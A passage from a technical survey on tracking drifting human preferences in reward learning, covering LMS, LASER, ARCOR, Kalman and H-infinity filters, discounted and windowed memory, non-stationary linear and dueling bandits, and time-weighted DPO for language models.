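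LMS can also be optimal under a different criterion when errors are random. Azizan and Hassibi explain that if θ is normally distributed around w_0 with covariance ηI and the errors are standard normal, LMS minimises the expected value of the exponential of half the error energy. This criterion penalises a few very large errors much more heavily than many moderate ones. The follow-up article, Hassibi, Sayed and Kailath (1996), *H∞ optimality of the LMS algorithm*, also covers the error that remains after the system has seen the current rating. The minimax rule for that error is normalised LMS, which adapts the step to the scale of the input.

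Reward models are usually neural networks, for which the result is weaker. Hassibi and colleagues proved that backpropagation, the usual way to compute training updates for a network, keeps the ratio close to 1 if the starting weights are close enough to the true ones and the disturbances are small enough. Outside those limits the ratio can be arbitrarily large, and an adversary has good reason to use large disturbances. Azizan and Hassibi extended the minimax theorem to nonlinear models, other losses and a wider family of updates called mirror descent. The extension requires a step size small enough to keep a certain function of the weights convex for every example (*A Stochastic Interpretation of Stochastic Mirror Descent*, 2019).

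### Last-step minimax prediction

Moroshko and Crammer (2013), in *A Last-Step Regression Algorithm for Non-Stationary Online Learning*, built drift into the minimax problem. In every round, their algorithm, LASER (last-step adaptive regressor), chooses the prediction that would be best if the round were the last and an adversary were about to choose the rating. Looking only one step ahead makes the problem solvable by hand. Forster had used this approach in 1999 for a fixed θ.

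**The penalty on movement.** A benchmark that can move freely fits any ratings perfectly, so LASER charges it for moving. A path of weight vectors u_1, …, u_T costs

Q_T = b‖u_1‖² + c Σ ‖u_(s+1) − u_s‖² + Σ (y_s − x_sᵀu_s)².

The constant c sets the penalty for movement. The learner chooses its prediction ŷ_T to minimise the largest value, over y_T, of its total squared loss minus the smallest penalised loss of any path.

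**The recursion.** Let P_t(u) be the cost of the cheapest path that ends at u in round t. Such a path must have come from some earlier point u′, so

P_t(u) = min over u′ of [P_(t−1)(u′) + c‖u − u′‖²] + (y_t − x_tᵀu)².

If P_(t−1) is quadratic, so is P_t. It has the form uᵀD_t u − 2uᵀe_t + f_t, and completing the square gives

D_t = (D_(t−1)⁻¹ + I/c)⁻¹ + x_t x_tᵀ,

e_t = (I + D_(t−1)/c)⁻¹ e_(t−1) + y_t x_t,

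starting from D_1 = bI + x_1x_1ᵀ and e_1 = y_1x_1. (In this derivation e_t is a vector, not the LMS prediction error.) D_t plays the part of the accumulated evidence Σ⁻¹ in recursive least squares, except that each round discounts the old evidence before adding the new.

**The adversarial rating.** The terms that involve the last rating or prediction are

(x_Tᵀ D_T⁻¹ x_T) y_T² + 2y_T(m − ŷ_T) + ŷ_T²,

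where m = x_Tᵀ D_T⁻¹ (I + D_(T−1)/c)⁻¹ e_(T−1). This expression has no maximum if y_T can be any number, so Moroshko and Crammer restrict ratings to the range from −Y to Y. The adversary's best choice is then one of the two ends, and the learner has to minimise 2Y|m − ŷ_T| + ŷ_T². The answer is ŷ_T = m, cut back to ±Y if it lies outside the range. Since Y may be unknown, LASER skips the cut and predicts m.

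**The update.** Setting Σ_t = D_t⁻¹ and w_t = D_t⁻¹e_t puts the method in a familiar form. With A_t = Σ_(t−1) + I/c,

ŷ_t = x_tᵀw_(t−1) / (1 + x_tᵀA_t x_t),

w_t = w_(t−1) + A_t x_t (y_t − x_tᵀw_(t−1)) / (1 + x_tᵀA_t x_t),

Σ_t⁻¹ = A_t⁻¹ + x_t x_tᵀ.

The update of w and Σ differs from recursive least squares only by the added I/c. This term widens the uncertainty by the same amount in every direction each round, much as the drift step enlarges a bounding ellipsoid. If c = ∞, the penalty on movement is infinite, the term disappears, and the method becomes the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster, a close relative of recursive least squares designed for a fixed θ.

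### Three rounds of LASER

Take one feature equal to 1, with b = 1, c = 10, a starting estimate of 0 and ratings of 1, 1 and 0. The starting value of Σ makes A_1 = 1/b = 1.

| Round | Rating | A | Prediction | Gain | Estimate | Estimate if c = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.313 | 0.375 | 0.688 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.466 | 0.322 | 0.466 | 0.500 |

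In round 2, for instance, A is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 and the gain is 0.6/1.6 = 0.375, so the estimate moves from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.688.

In the third round, the prediction equals the estimate after a rating of 0. This always happens, because LASER predicts as if it had already received a rating of 0 for the outcome. This pulls predictions towards the middle of the range, as a hedge against an adversary who can choose either end. The pull is stronger for outcomes whose features the system has seen less often, so ŷ and the estimated reward xᵀw can rank outcomes differently.

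The gain for c = ∞ is 1/(t + 1), which tends to zero. With c = 10 it settles at about 0.27, where each round adds as much uncertainty as a rating removes. For large c it settles near 1/√c. Suppose that after 5,000 ratings the true weight falls from 1 to 0.5. Ignoring random error, LASER comes within 0.05 of the new weight after 8 ratings, while the stationary method needs about 45,000. But a single rating that is false by 1 moves LASER's estimate by 0.27, compared with 0.0002 for the stationary method.

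### ARCOR and the two measures of drift

Vaits and colleagues compare LASER with ARCOR, which restores the gain by resetting Σ. ARCOR runs a version of least squares until the smallest eigenvalue of Σ drops below a threshold, then sets Σ back to the identity matrix. The reset discards the accumulated confidence in the current estimate but keeps the estimate itself. After each update, ARCOR also projects the estimate back into a ball of fixed radius. The thresholds fall over time, which tends to make the intervals between resets longer.

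With one feature equal to 1 and a threshold of 0.1, for example, the gain falls from 1/2 to 1/11 over ten ratings and then jumps back to 1/2. Because the timing of these resets depends only on the features, an adversary who knows which outcomes the system showed can predict the next reset and lie just after it.

The guarantees depend on how far the benchmark moves, measured by its path length V₁ or the sum of its squared steps V₂. If V₂ is small enough relative to T and the algorithm's settings suit the drift, LASER's regret is of order T^(2/3) V₂^(1/3). ARCOR's is of order T^(1/2) V₁^(1/2) log T. With no drift, suitable settings make both logarithmic in T.

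LASER's exponents come from a compromise over c. Charging for movement adds cV₂ to the bound. Keeping the gain above zero makes the method react to random error, which adds a term proportional to T/√c. The sum is smallest at

c = (√2 T Y² d X / V₂)^(2/3),

where d is the number of features and X is the largest length of a feature vector.

If θ moves by the same distance ν in every round, LASER's bound is of order Tν^(2/3) and ARCOR's is of order Tν^(1/2) log T, so LASER's is smaller for any realistic step. If the steps instead shrink like t^(−κ), ARCOR's bound is smaller in the long run when κ exceeds about 0.7.

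With a single jump, ARCOR's bound also eventually becomes smaller than LASER's, but for the swap of weights in the introductory example this takes about 40 million rounds, ignoring constants. Over 1,000 rounds, the same formulas give bounds of about 79 for LASER and 184 for ARCOR. If the swap is spread over 1,000 small steps, LASER's bound drops to about 8, while ARCOR's doesn't change because V₁ is the same whether the swap is sudden or gradual.

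### How the methods performed in simulations

Moroshko and Crammer ran 2,000 rounds with 20 features, of which only two mattered at any time. When the true weights rotated at a constant rate, LASER had the lowest cumulative loss, which agrees with the bounds. When the rotation slowed over time but the relevant pair of features changed every 50 rounds, ARCOR did better than LASER. This doesn't agree with the bounds, which are for the worst case and need not predict which method does better on a particular sequence. The 39 changes of features add large jumps to the drift, and ignoring constants, the bounds are about 680 for LASER and 2,700 for ARCOR.

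Vaits and colleagues also tested how well the methods cancel artificial echoes in speech. On a signal with changing echo strength, LASER did worse than every method except one that made no allowance for drift. Vaits and colleagues attribute this to LASER being designed for the worst case, whereas speech is highly regular. ARCOR did best, ahead of a method that resets on a fixed schedule. On a second signal, whose drift grew over time, the fixed-schedule method beat both ARCOR and LASER. Normalised LMS was neither the best nor the worst in any of their tests. None of these tests used human preferences or deliberately false feedback, so they show only how the methods follow drift.

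### The Kalman filter and the H-infinity filter

In the model behind the Kalman filter, θ takes a random step in each round and every rating has a random error. If the steps and errors are independent and normally distributed with known covariances, the filter has the smallest possible mean squared error. For steps with covariance I/c and errors with variance 1, the filter updates w and Σ exactly as LASER does, because the path that minimizes Q_T is also the most probable path in this model. The two methods differ only in that LASER shrinks the Kalman filter's prediction, xᵀw, towards zero.

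The two methods differ more in the conditions their guarantees require. The Kalman filter's optimality depends on the probability model, which a strategic rater or an attacker need not follow. LASER's regret bound holds for any sequence of bounded ratings and features, even one that an adversary designed.

Moroshko and Crammer also adapted an H-infinity filter to drifting weights. For a chosen a > 1, its total squared error against any path of weights u_t is at most

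a Σ (y_t − x_tᵀu_t)² + b‖u_1‖² + cV₂.

Like LASER, it adds I/c to its uncertainty in every round, but it reacts more strongly to each rating. With one feature equal to 1, a = 2 and c = 10, its gain settles at 0.54, twice LASER's. It suits ratings that a linear model fits almost perfectly. In the simulations with a slowing rotation, it beat ARCOR when there was no random error, but its performance fell when there was some. Its regret bound is also weaker when there is random error, because the bound multiplies the benchmark's own loss by at least 4.

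### Setting the price of movement

Choosing c requires knowing the drift in advance. For a one-feature problem with T = 1,000 and X = Y = 1, the formula gives c = 200 for a sudden change of 0.71 and c = 20,000 for the same change spread over 1,000 rounds. The corresponding gains are about 0.07 and 0.007. If the designers expect gradual drift and the change is sudden, LASER needs 326 ratings instead of 33 to close 90% of the gap.

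*Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting* (Jacobsen and Cutkosky, 2024) removed this requirement by combining the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster with a forgetting factor learned online. The regret is of order √(dTP) or d log T, whichever is larger. P measures how much the benchmark's movement changes its errors on recent examples, and it is at most proportional to V₁ when the weights and features are bounded. Jacobsen and Cutkosky also proved a matching lower bound, so no method can do better in general when the weights are unbounded.

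Better rates are possible when the weights are bounded, but achieving them can take a lot of computation. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Regret via Discounted-to-Dynamic Reduction*, list methods with regret of order T^(1/3) V₁^(2/3). For one of them, the computation per round includes a term that grows as T^23, which is about 10^69 steps when T is 1,000. Another has a factor of d^3.5 in its regret. *Dimension-Optimal Dynamic Regret in Exp-Concave Online Learning* (2026) studies how much of the dependence on d is unavoidable.

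Using squared steps also has limits. *An Equivalence Between Static and Dynamic Regret Minimization* (2024) proves that no algorithm can guarantee regret of order √(TV₂) for general convex losses. This rate would be better than LASER's whenever V₂ is below T.

For large reward models, the choice between LMS and LASER may depend on computation. With 4,096 features, LMS updates 4,096 numbers after each rating, while LASER keeps a matrix of nearly 17 million entries. A direct implementation of LASER also inverts or decomposes that matrix in every round, which takes tens of billions of operations.

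### Comparisons instead of ratings

The H-infinity guarantee and LASER's regret bound both apply to numerical ratings and squared errors. Most preference data consists of comparisons, and scoring a win as 1 and a loss as −1 makes the H-infinity guarantee almost useless. Suppose a user chooses the more accurate answer 62% of the time, so the average score is about 0.24. Each score is far from this average, so the disturbance energy over 1,000 honest comparisons is about 940. The guarantee only limits LMS's squared error to that amount, although predicting 0 every time would give an error of about 60. LMS's error can actually be this large. With the largest permitted step and the same pair of features each time, LMS predicts that the user will repeat the last choice, and its squared error is about 940.

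Moroshko and Crammer (2014), in *Selective Sampling with Drift*, applied the last-step method directly to labels of 1 and −1. The minimax prediction is the sign of LASER's prediction, and the resulting algorithm, LASEC, updates only after a mistake. The part of its mistake bound due to drift grows roughly as T^(1/3) V₂^(2/3), with V₂ measured over the rounds in which LASEC updates.

A second version requests a label with probability a/(a + |m|), where m is LASER's prediction and a is a chosen constant, so it requests fewer labels when predictions are clear. Moroshko and Crammer tested it on 10,000 synthetic examples whose true weights changed every 500 rounds. A competing method did best before the first change, but by then it had almost stopped requesting labels, so it could not correct its errors. The new version kept its accuracy when it requested about 40% of the labels, but at 10% every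 method performed poorly. A system that asks users for less feedback to save them effort will therefore be slower to adapt when their preferences change.

LASEC still fits squared errors internally, whereas the appropriate loss for the Bradley–Terry model is logistic loss, the negative log of the probability that the model assigned to the observed choice. Xie and colleagues proved a regret bound for this loss under drift. For weights of length at most B and features of bounded length, the regret is of order dB log(BT) + √(dBTV₁), and the computation per round grows only as d², ignoring logarithmic factors. Earlier methods for logistic loss under drift either had a factor of e^B in their regret, which is large for users with strong preferences, or needed the impractical computation described above.

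### When false ratings are the target

Regret bounds of this kind compare the learner's predictions with the ratings it received, even if those ratings are false. Suppose someone falsifies 200 consecutive ratings so that a true weight of 1 looks like 0. With c = 10, LASER's estimate falls below 0.1 after eight false ratings. The benchmark can also move from 1 to 0 and back, with V₂ of only 2, so the learner's regret can be small while its estimate is badly wrong for nearly 200 rounds. The H-infinity ratio does measure errors against the true reward, but the 200 false ratings raise the permitted error energy by 200, which allows an error of 1 in each of those rounds.

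A regret bound still limits the true error indirectly. Let R be the bound on regret when the benchmark is the true path θ_t. The error in predicting the true reward is the difference between the prediction and the rating plus the disturbance in the rating. Since (a + b)² is at most 2a² + 2b², the total squared error is at most

4 Σ v_t² + 2R.

If 20 of 1,000 ratings are wrong by 1 and the rest are exact, the first term is 80. If 500 are wrong by 1, the term is 2,000, more than the error of 1,000 from ignoring the user and always predicting 0.

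## How fast to forget old feedback

LASER discounts old evidence a little every round, while ARCOR discards its accumulated confidence at intervals. Both are versions of more general ways to limit memory. A sliding window keeps only the latest w answers. Exponential discounting multiplies the weight of every past answer by a forgetting factor γ each round, so an answer k rounds old has weight γ^k. A restart discards everything, either on a schedule or after the system detects a change. Discounting needs little storage because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the system can update its weighted totals without storing individual answers. A window has to store its answers to remove them later.

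All of these methods require choosing how long to remember feedback. A long memory averages out random errors, while a short one follows changes in θ but gives each false answer more influence.

### The best memory for steady drift

Suppose a user keeps rating the same kind of outcome, so there is only one number θ_t to estimate. The discounted average is

m_t = γ m_(t−1) + (1 − γ) y_t.

Write h for 1 − γ. An answer that is k rounds old then has weight hγ^k in the average. If the ratings have independent errors with variance σ², the variance of the average is

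σ²h²(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = σ²h/(2 − h) ≈ σ²h/2.

The average age of the answers, weighted in the same way, is (1 − h)/h, or about 1/h. If θ moves by v in the same direction every round, the average therefore trails it by about v/h. The expected squared error is the sum of the two effects:

σ²h/2 + v²/h².

Setting the derivative σ²/2 − 2v²/h³ to zero gives h = (4v²/σ²)^(1/3). With σ = 1 and v = 0.001, h is about 0.016, so the memory is 1/h ≈ 63 answers. The squared error is then 0.012, two-thirds of it from random error and one-third from lag. Drift that is ten times slower makes the best memory only 4.6 times as long.

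A memory that is too long usually adds more error than one that is too short. Under the same formula, a memory five times too long multiplies the squared error by about 8.5, while one five times too short multiplies it by about 3.4. If the answers are honest but designers are unsure how fast preferences move, a shorter memory is the safer choice.

The formula also works for comparisons if it is used to estimate a win rate. In the introductory example, swapping the weights lowers the more accurate answer's win rate from 62% to 38%. If the swap is spread over 1,000 comparisons, the rate falls by about 0.00024 per comparison. Each result has a variance of about 0.24, so the best memory is about 100 comparisons, with a typical error of about 4 percentage points. These figures are for a single pair of answer types, and one user may take a long time to make 100 such comparisons.

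Averaging the last w answers gives a squared error of about σ²/w + v²w²/4. Substituting w = 2/h turns this into the formula for discounting, so the best window, 126 answers, is exactly as accurate as the best discounted average. Scheduled restarts do worse under steady drift because the estimate uses very few answers just after each restart. With the same σ and v, the best interval between restarts is about 315 answers, and the squared error averages 0.028, more than twice that of the best window.

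Once 126 new answers have arrived after a sudden change, the window contains no outdated answers, while the discounted average still gives outdated answers 13% of the weight. Restarting at the moment of the change removes them immediately, but this requires knowing when the change happens.

### When the learner also chooses what to show

A bandit algorithm receives feedback only on the options it shows, so it also has to decide when to try options it knows little about. The algorithm that Wang and colleagues analyse fits θ by discounted least squares and shows the option x with the highest value of

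⟨x, θ̂_t⟩ + β_t √(xᵀV_t⁻¹x).

The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. V_t is the matrix of accumulated evidence, updated by

V_(t+1) = γV_t + x_t x_tᵀ + (1 − γ)λI,

where λ is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. Without discounting, the bonus can only shrink, which is how the neural bandits in the PRISM simulations stopped exploring. With discounting, it grows again when there is no new feedback. For example, take γ = 0.984, λ = 1 and a feature on which the system has the equivalent of 100 answers. If the next 126 rounds reveal nothing about that feature, its bonus becomes 2.7 times as large.

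The regret bound has the same structure as the squared error above. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it is

P_T/(1 − γ)^(3/2) + d(1 − γ)^(1/2) T,

with one term for drift and one for random error. Setting 1 − γ = √(P_T/(dT)) makes the two equal and gives regret of order d^(3/4) P_T^(1/4) T^(3/4). For the swap of weights over 1,000 rounds, with d = 2, this means a memory of about 53 answers.

The lower bound given earlier, of order d^(2/3) P_T^(1/3) T^(2/3), is smaller. Three early papers, one each on windows, discounting and restarts, claimed to match it, but Touati and Vincent found an error in their proofs. To see what can go wrong, suppose the user's weights fall from (1.0, 0.5) to (0.75, 0.25), a distance of 0.35. Before the change, the user rates an answer with features (1, 1) at 1.5. After it, the user rates an answer with features (1, 0) at 0.75. The only weights that fit both ratings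 are (0.75, 0.75), which are 0.5 away from the new weights, farther than the weights moved. Discounting the older rating doesn't help, because these weights fit both ratings exactly.

This can't happen if every option has only one non-zero feature, because the estimate of each weight is then an average of that weight's own past values. Under this "orthogonal" condition, the original rates are correct. Without it, the corrected bound for all three methods was of order d^(7/8) P_T^(1/4) T^(3/4). Wang and colleagues improved the dependence on d by making γ depend on d. They also simplified the analysis by measuring the errors from drift and from randomness in the same norm, which requires only one evidence matrix. Earlier work on discounting measured them in different norms and needed a second matrix.

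Wang and colleagues said it was unclear whether any method could reach the optimal rate when the available options change from round to round, as answers to different prompts do. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions*, showed that it is possible if the path length is known. They divide time into blocks and restart the learner at the start of each. Within a block, they treat θ as fixed and the drift as an error in the linear model, which is at most proportional to the block's path length P_I. Some algorithms can tolerate such errors without knowing their size, and have regret of order √n + nP_I on a block of n rounds (ignoring d). Adding up blocks of length Δ gives

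T/√Δ + ΔP_T,

which is smallest when Δ is of order (T/P_T)^(2/3). The total is then of order T^(2/3) P_T^(1/3), as in the lower bound. For the swap over 1,000 rounds, the blocks would be about 126 rounds long.

Hu and colleagues handle an unknown amount of drift by running several learners, each set for a different size of model error, with a master algorithm that chooses among them. Their bound grows as d^(5/6), faster than the lower bound's d^(2/3). They also assume that the path of θ is fixed before the interaction starts, so the guarantee doesn't cover users whose preferences change in response to what the system shows them.

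### Yes-or-no feedback

Many systems receive only a click or a thumbs-up, whose probability is a nonlinear function of the reward, such as the logistic function σ. Comparisons between two options have the same form if x is the difference between their features. Bandits with this kind of feedback are called generalised linear bandits.

Answers are much less informative where the logistic curve is flat. Its slope is 0.25 at a reward of 0 but only 0.0066 at 5, where the user says yes 99% of the time and a change in θ hardly affects the answers. Regret bounds therefore depend on the smallest slope that the allowed weights can produce. Faury, Russac and colleagues (2021), in *Regret Bounds for Generalized Linear Bandits under Parameter Drift*, pointed out that earlier proofs assumed the fitted weights would stay within the allowed set. Under drift the weights can leave it, and in simulations they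 often did. Enlarging the set would increase the regret bound exponentially. If feature vectors have length at most 1, raising the limit on θ's length by 3 multiplies the bound by about 20.

When θ is fixed, the usual remedy is to replace the estimate with the closest allowed one. Under drift, Faury and colleagues had to control both learning error, which comes from randomness in the answers, and tracking error, which comes from old answers that reflect an outdated θ. The two errors were measured with different distances, so choosing the closest point under one could break the guarantee for the other. They designed a more elaborate projection that preserves both guarantees, with regret of order T^(4/5) P_T^(1/5) in general and T^(2/3) P_T^(1/3) under the orthogonal condition.

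Wang and colleagues use a single measure, so the ordinary projection works and their bound grows as T^(3/4) P_T^(1/4), the same rate as for ratings. For logistic feedback, they also reduce the penalty for small slopes. When the smallest slope is 0.0066, the slope factor in the bound is about 150 for Faury and colleagues' method, 43 for the general version of Wang and colleagues' method, and 12 for its logistic version.

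These methods refit θ to the stored answers in every round, and no one has proved that the projection can be computed in a reasonable time. *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (Lee and Oh, 2026) avoids both problems by replacing the loss for the newest answer with a quadratic approximation and taking one step from the current estimate, discounting the curvature accumulated from earlier answers. The work per round grows as d³ and the memory as d², no matter how long the system has run, and the regret bound is of the same order as for the earlier methods.

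| Method | Feedback | Regret, ignoring logarithms and slope factors |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | Ratings | d^(2/3) P_T^(1/3) T^(2/3) |
| Hu and colleagues | Ratings | d^(5/6) P_T^(1/3) T^(2/3) |
| Wang and colleagues | Ratings | d^(3/4) P_T^(1/4) T^(3/4) |
| Lee and Oh | Yes or no | d^(3/4) P_T^(1/4) T^(3/4) |
| Faury and colleagues | Yes or no | d^(9/10) P_T^(1/5) T^(4/5) |

For yes-or-no feedback on changing options, the gap between T^(3/4) and T^(2/3) is still open.

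### When the amount of drift is unknown

The best γ or block length in these results depends on P_T, which a designer rarely knows in advance. One solution, called bandit-over-bandit, lets a second bandit algorithm choose the memory length. It divides time into blocks, tries a different window or forgetting factor in each, and favours the settings that earned the most reward. For sliding windows under the orthogonal condition, this experimentation adds a term of order T^(3/4) to the regret. Over a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 32,000, while T^(2/3) is 10,000.

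Wei and Luo's MASTER algorithm (2021) instead tests for change on several time scales and restarts when it detects any. It achieves the optimal dependence on P_T and T for both ratings and yes-or-no feedback without knowing the drift, but its guarantee holds only if the set of options stays the same in every round. Wang and colleagues describe it as discounting with only two settings, γ = 1 to continue and γ = 0 to restart. They leave open how to adjust γ continuously, which is hard because each round provides feedback on only one option.

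With full feedback, the learner can calculate how every candidate setting would have performed. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning Achieves Uniform Discounted Regret* (2026) studies how *strongly adaptive* learners, which have low regret on every interval of time, can then do well for many discount factors at once. *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret for Unconstrained Linear Bandits* (2026) explains that many such techniques either don't carry over to bandit feedback or give worse rates there.

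Restarting hurts performance partly because it discards too much. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) studies an algorithm that overestimates the value of untried actions so that it will explore them. A full restart raises every estimate to its theoretical maximum. The paper's partial restart raises each estimate only by the most the true value could have changed, given a known limit on drift. This resembles enlarging an uncertainty ellipsoid by one round of drift instead of starting again from the largest plausible one.

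Their adaptive restart also estimates whether relearning is worth the time. Suppose the system earned 40 points in the period when it was learning, has earned 90 in its best period since, and now earns 60 per period. With two periods left, continuing should earn 120 and restarting should earn 130 (40 while relearning, then 90), so it restarts. With one period left, it continues, because 60 is more than 40. In two simulated environments, the new kinds of restart reduced dynamic regret by up to 74% and 91%. Neither environment included human feedback, and one was designed to make exploration difficult, which favours methods that keep what they have learned.

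Forgetting can also be selective when only some preferences change. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested their method, PEARL, on simulated users. They reversed the preferences of 75% of the users over three training epochs, then held them fixed. Every method's reward fell sharply during the change. PEARL's reward then recovered from 0.589 to 0.641, overtook that of a greedy method in the fourth epoch and finished 3.6 points ahead. They say exploration during the change provided information that became useful once preferences settled.

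### Choosing pairs to compare

In a dueling bandit problem, the learner picks two of K items in each round and sees which one the user prefers. The theory usually uses no features, and it allows each pair its own win probability, so preferences need not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, gave the first dynamic-regret bounds for this problem. They measure regret by how often the current best item would beat the items shown, rather than by average win rates against all items.

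Saha and Gupta's algorithm runs two copies of a standard bandit method, each of which chooses one item and receives a reward if that item wins. After each round, both copies add a small share of their total weight to every item, so an item that used to lose can recover quickly when tastes change. If preferences among K items switch S times over T rounds, the regret is of order √(SKT). If they change continuously, it is of order V_T^(1/3) K^(1/3) T^(2/3), where V_T is the sum of the largest change in any win probability from each round to the next. Saha and Gupta also proved matching lower bounds, so regret depends on time and drift in the same way whether the feedback is comparisons or ratings.

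Achieving these rates requires knowing S or V_T in advance. If S is unknown, the bound rises to S√(KT). With 10 items, 100,000 rounds and 16 switches, the bound is 16,000 instead of 4,000.

Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, studied abrupt changes in preferences, such as when a different person uses a shared music account. Their algorithm, Beat the Winner Reset, keeps a champion and tests it against one challenger at a time. The first of the two to reach a target number of wins becomes the champion for the next round. The target rises each time the champion survives and returns to its starting value when the champion loses. If the best item wins at least 62% of its comparisons, the target is 47 wins for a new champion and 116 for one that has survived nine challenges. A long-standing champion is therefore hard to remove by chance, but once a challenger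 replaces it, the algorithm responds quickly again.

The algorithm doesn't need to know the number of changes or the total number of rounds, but it does need a lower limit on the best item's winning margin. Its guarantee covers only "weak" regret, which is zero whenever either of the two items shown is the best one. This suits a user who can ignore the worse option. For regret that counts both items, Kolpaczki and colleagues monitor every pair (4,950 pairs for 100 items) and restart when any pair's win rate differs enough between the two halves of a recent window.

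### Which preference shifts a learner can track

Many changes in preference don't matter to the learner, because an item it already shows remains nearly as good as the best. In *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, Suk and Agarwal (2023) count a shift as significant only when every item has had substantial regret over some period since the last significant shift. They ask whether a learner can achieve regret that depends only on the number of significant shifts, without knowing that number in advance.

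If the only assumption is that one item beats all the others at any given time, a learner can't guarantee low regret even when no significant shift occurs. Suppose item 1 narrowly beats item 2, item 2 narrowly beats item 3, and item 1 always beats item 3. In each round, a fair coin decides whether this order or its reverse applies. Item 2 is always close to the best, so there is no significant shift, and a learner that always showed item 2 would have almost no regret. But each item beats each of the others half the time on average, so the learner can't tell from comparisons which item is safe. Any algorithm has regret of at least T/8 over T rounds on some arrangement of the items.

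Tracking becomes possible under two further conditions. Suppose i ranks above j and j above k. Strong stochastic transitivity means that i's margin over k is at least as large as both i's margin over j and j's margin over k. The stochastic triangle inequality means that i's margin over k is no larger than the sum of those two margins. The example breaks the second condition because item 1 always beats item 3, even though only two narrow margins separate them. Under both conditions, Suk and Agarwal achieve regret of order √(KL̃T), ignoring logarithmic factors, where L̃ is the unknown number of significant shifts, counting the initial period as one. They also show that this is impossible without both conditions.

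The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both conditions, because σ rises steadily and flattens as the difference in reward grows. This rules out the impossible case only if the model correctly describes each round's preferences. If the benchmark is the average win rate instead, *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (2024) improves on Saha and Gupta's bound, which was not optimal and required knowing the drift.

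### Training a language model on dated comparisons

Son and colleagues applied discounting to language models. They started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. DPO uses the fact that a model π trained to maximise a reward, with a penalty of strength τ for moving away from a reference model π_ref, reveals that reward through its own probabilities:

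r(x,a) = τ log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt x.

The last term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so the Bradley–Terry model applies directly to π. Non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), first released in 2024, adds a weight for the date of each comparison. If the user preferred answer a_i to answer b_i at time t_i, and the current time is T, the loss is

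−Σ γ^(T − t_i − 1) log σ(τ log(π(a_i|x_i)/π_ref(a_i|x_i)) − τ log(π(b_i|x_i)/π_ref(b_i|x_i))).

With γ = 1, the method is ordinary DPO. A smaller γ reduces the effect of old comparisons on the gradient without removing them. The method adds almost no computation, but every comparison needs a date.

The guarantee covers log-linear models, whose scores are linear in known features. It also requires a known limit B_T on the path length, enough data from every period, and a reference model whose answers vary in every feature direction. With 1 − γ = √(B_T/(dT)), the same choice as in Wang and colleagues' bandit bound, the loss of expected reward at time T is of order d B_T^(1/2) n^(−1/4) for n comparisons. If total drift stays fixed, halving this bound takes 16 times as many comparisons, compared with four times for standard methods with stable preferences. If θ drifts at a steady rate, B_T grows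 with n, and the bound doesn't shrink however long data is collected.

Son and colleagues simulated drift in three existing datasets, each spread over 100 time steps, and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2:

- For survey questions on global issues, they moved the preferred answers gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil.
- For general instructions from the UltraFeedback dataset, they switched from one reward model's judgements to another's at step 51, 66 or 81.
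- For potentially harmful requests, they changed the criterion from helpfulness to safety, either suddenly or gradually.

The experiments measured how often the trained model ranked a new pair of answers correctly by the latest preferences. On the survey questions, NS-DPO scored above 60% and unweighted methods about 55%. Adding the time step to the prompt so that the model could learn the trend made little difference. When the criterion changed gradually from helpfulness to safety, NS-DPO led by more than 10 percentage points. The lead reached about 20 points when the change was sudden and recent and affected most comparisons.

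The weights explain why recent changes produced the largest gains. If the switch happens at step 81, only 20% of the comparisons reflect the new preferences, so a model trained without weighting mostly learns the old ones. With γ = 0.95, the value used for UltraFeedback, the new comparisons have about 65% of the total weight. If the switch happens at step 51, their share is 50% without weighting and 93% with it.

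NS-DPO, which discounts old feedback, performed as well as ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback when preferences were stable and when no more than 70% of the older labels differed from the new ones. In a smaller synthetic test with eight weights, final accuracy was similar for any γ from 0.5 to 0.9, although smaller values needed more training steps. A sliding window eventually did as well as NS-DPO but took longer to train.

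The method had advantages in these experiments that it would lack in a real system. For the change from helpfulness to safety, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the date of the change, so that comparisons from before it had less than 1% of the weight of the newest ones. The labels came from reward models and interpolated surveys, and the drift ended early enough that the newest data reflected the final preferences. They also trained the model only once, and it would gradually go out of date afterwards.

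### Telling drift from inconsistency

Choosing γ for real people requires estimating how quickly their preferences change relative to the randomness in their answers. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines this problem for moral judgements. It notes that research on aligning models with moral preferences often records each person's views only once, and that a model trained on such data may fail to predict the same person's later decisions. Longitudinal data, which record the same people's answers at different times, can show whether and how their preferences change. Dating each comparison is not enough if different people answered at different times, because the answers may differ only because the people do.

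The repeated questions also need to be far enough apart for drift to show. In the averaging example, two ratings by the same person n rounds apart have an expected squared difference of 2σ² + v²n². With σ = 1 and v = 0.001, this is 2.01 after 100 rounds and 3 after 1,000, compared with 2 for a person whose preferences never change. If people drift in different directions and their errors are normally distributed, it takes about 80,000 pairs of ratings for the effect of drift to equal its standard error when the ratings are 100 rounds apart, but only about 16 pairs when they are 1,000 rounds apart. A company that asks the same question twice in one week will mostly measure inconsistency and learn little about how fast its model should forget.

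## Limiting the effect of false comparisons

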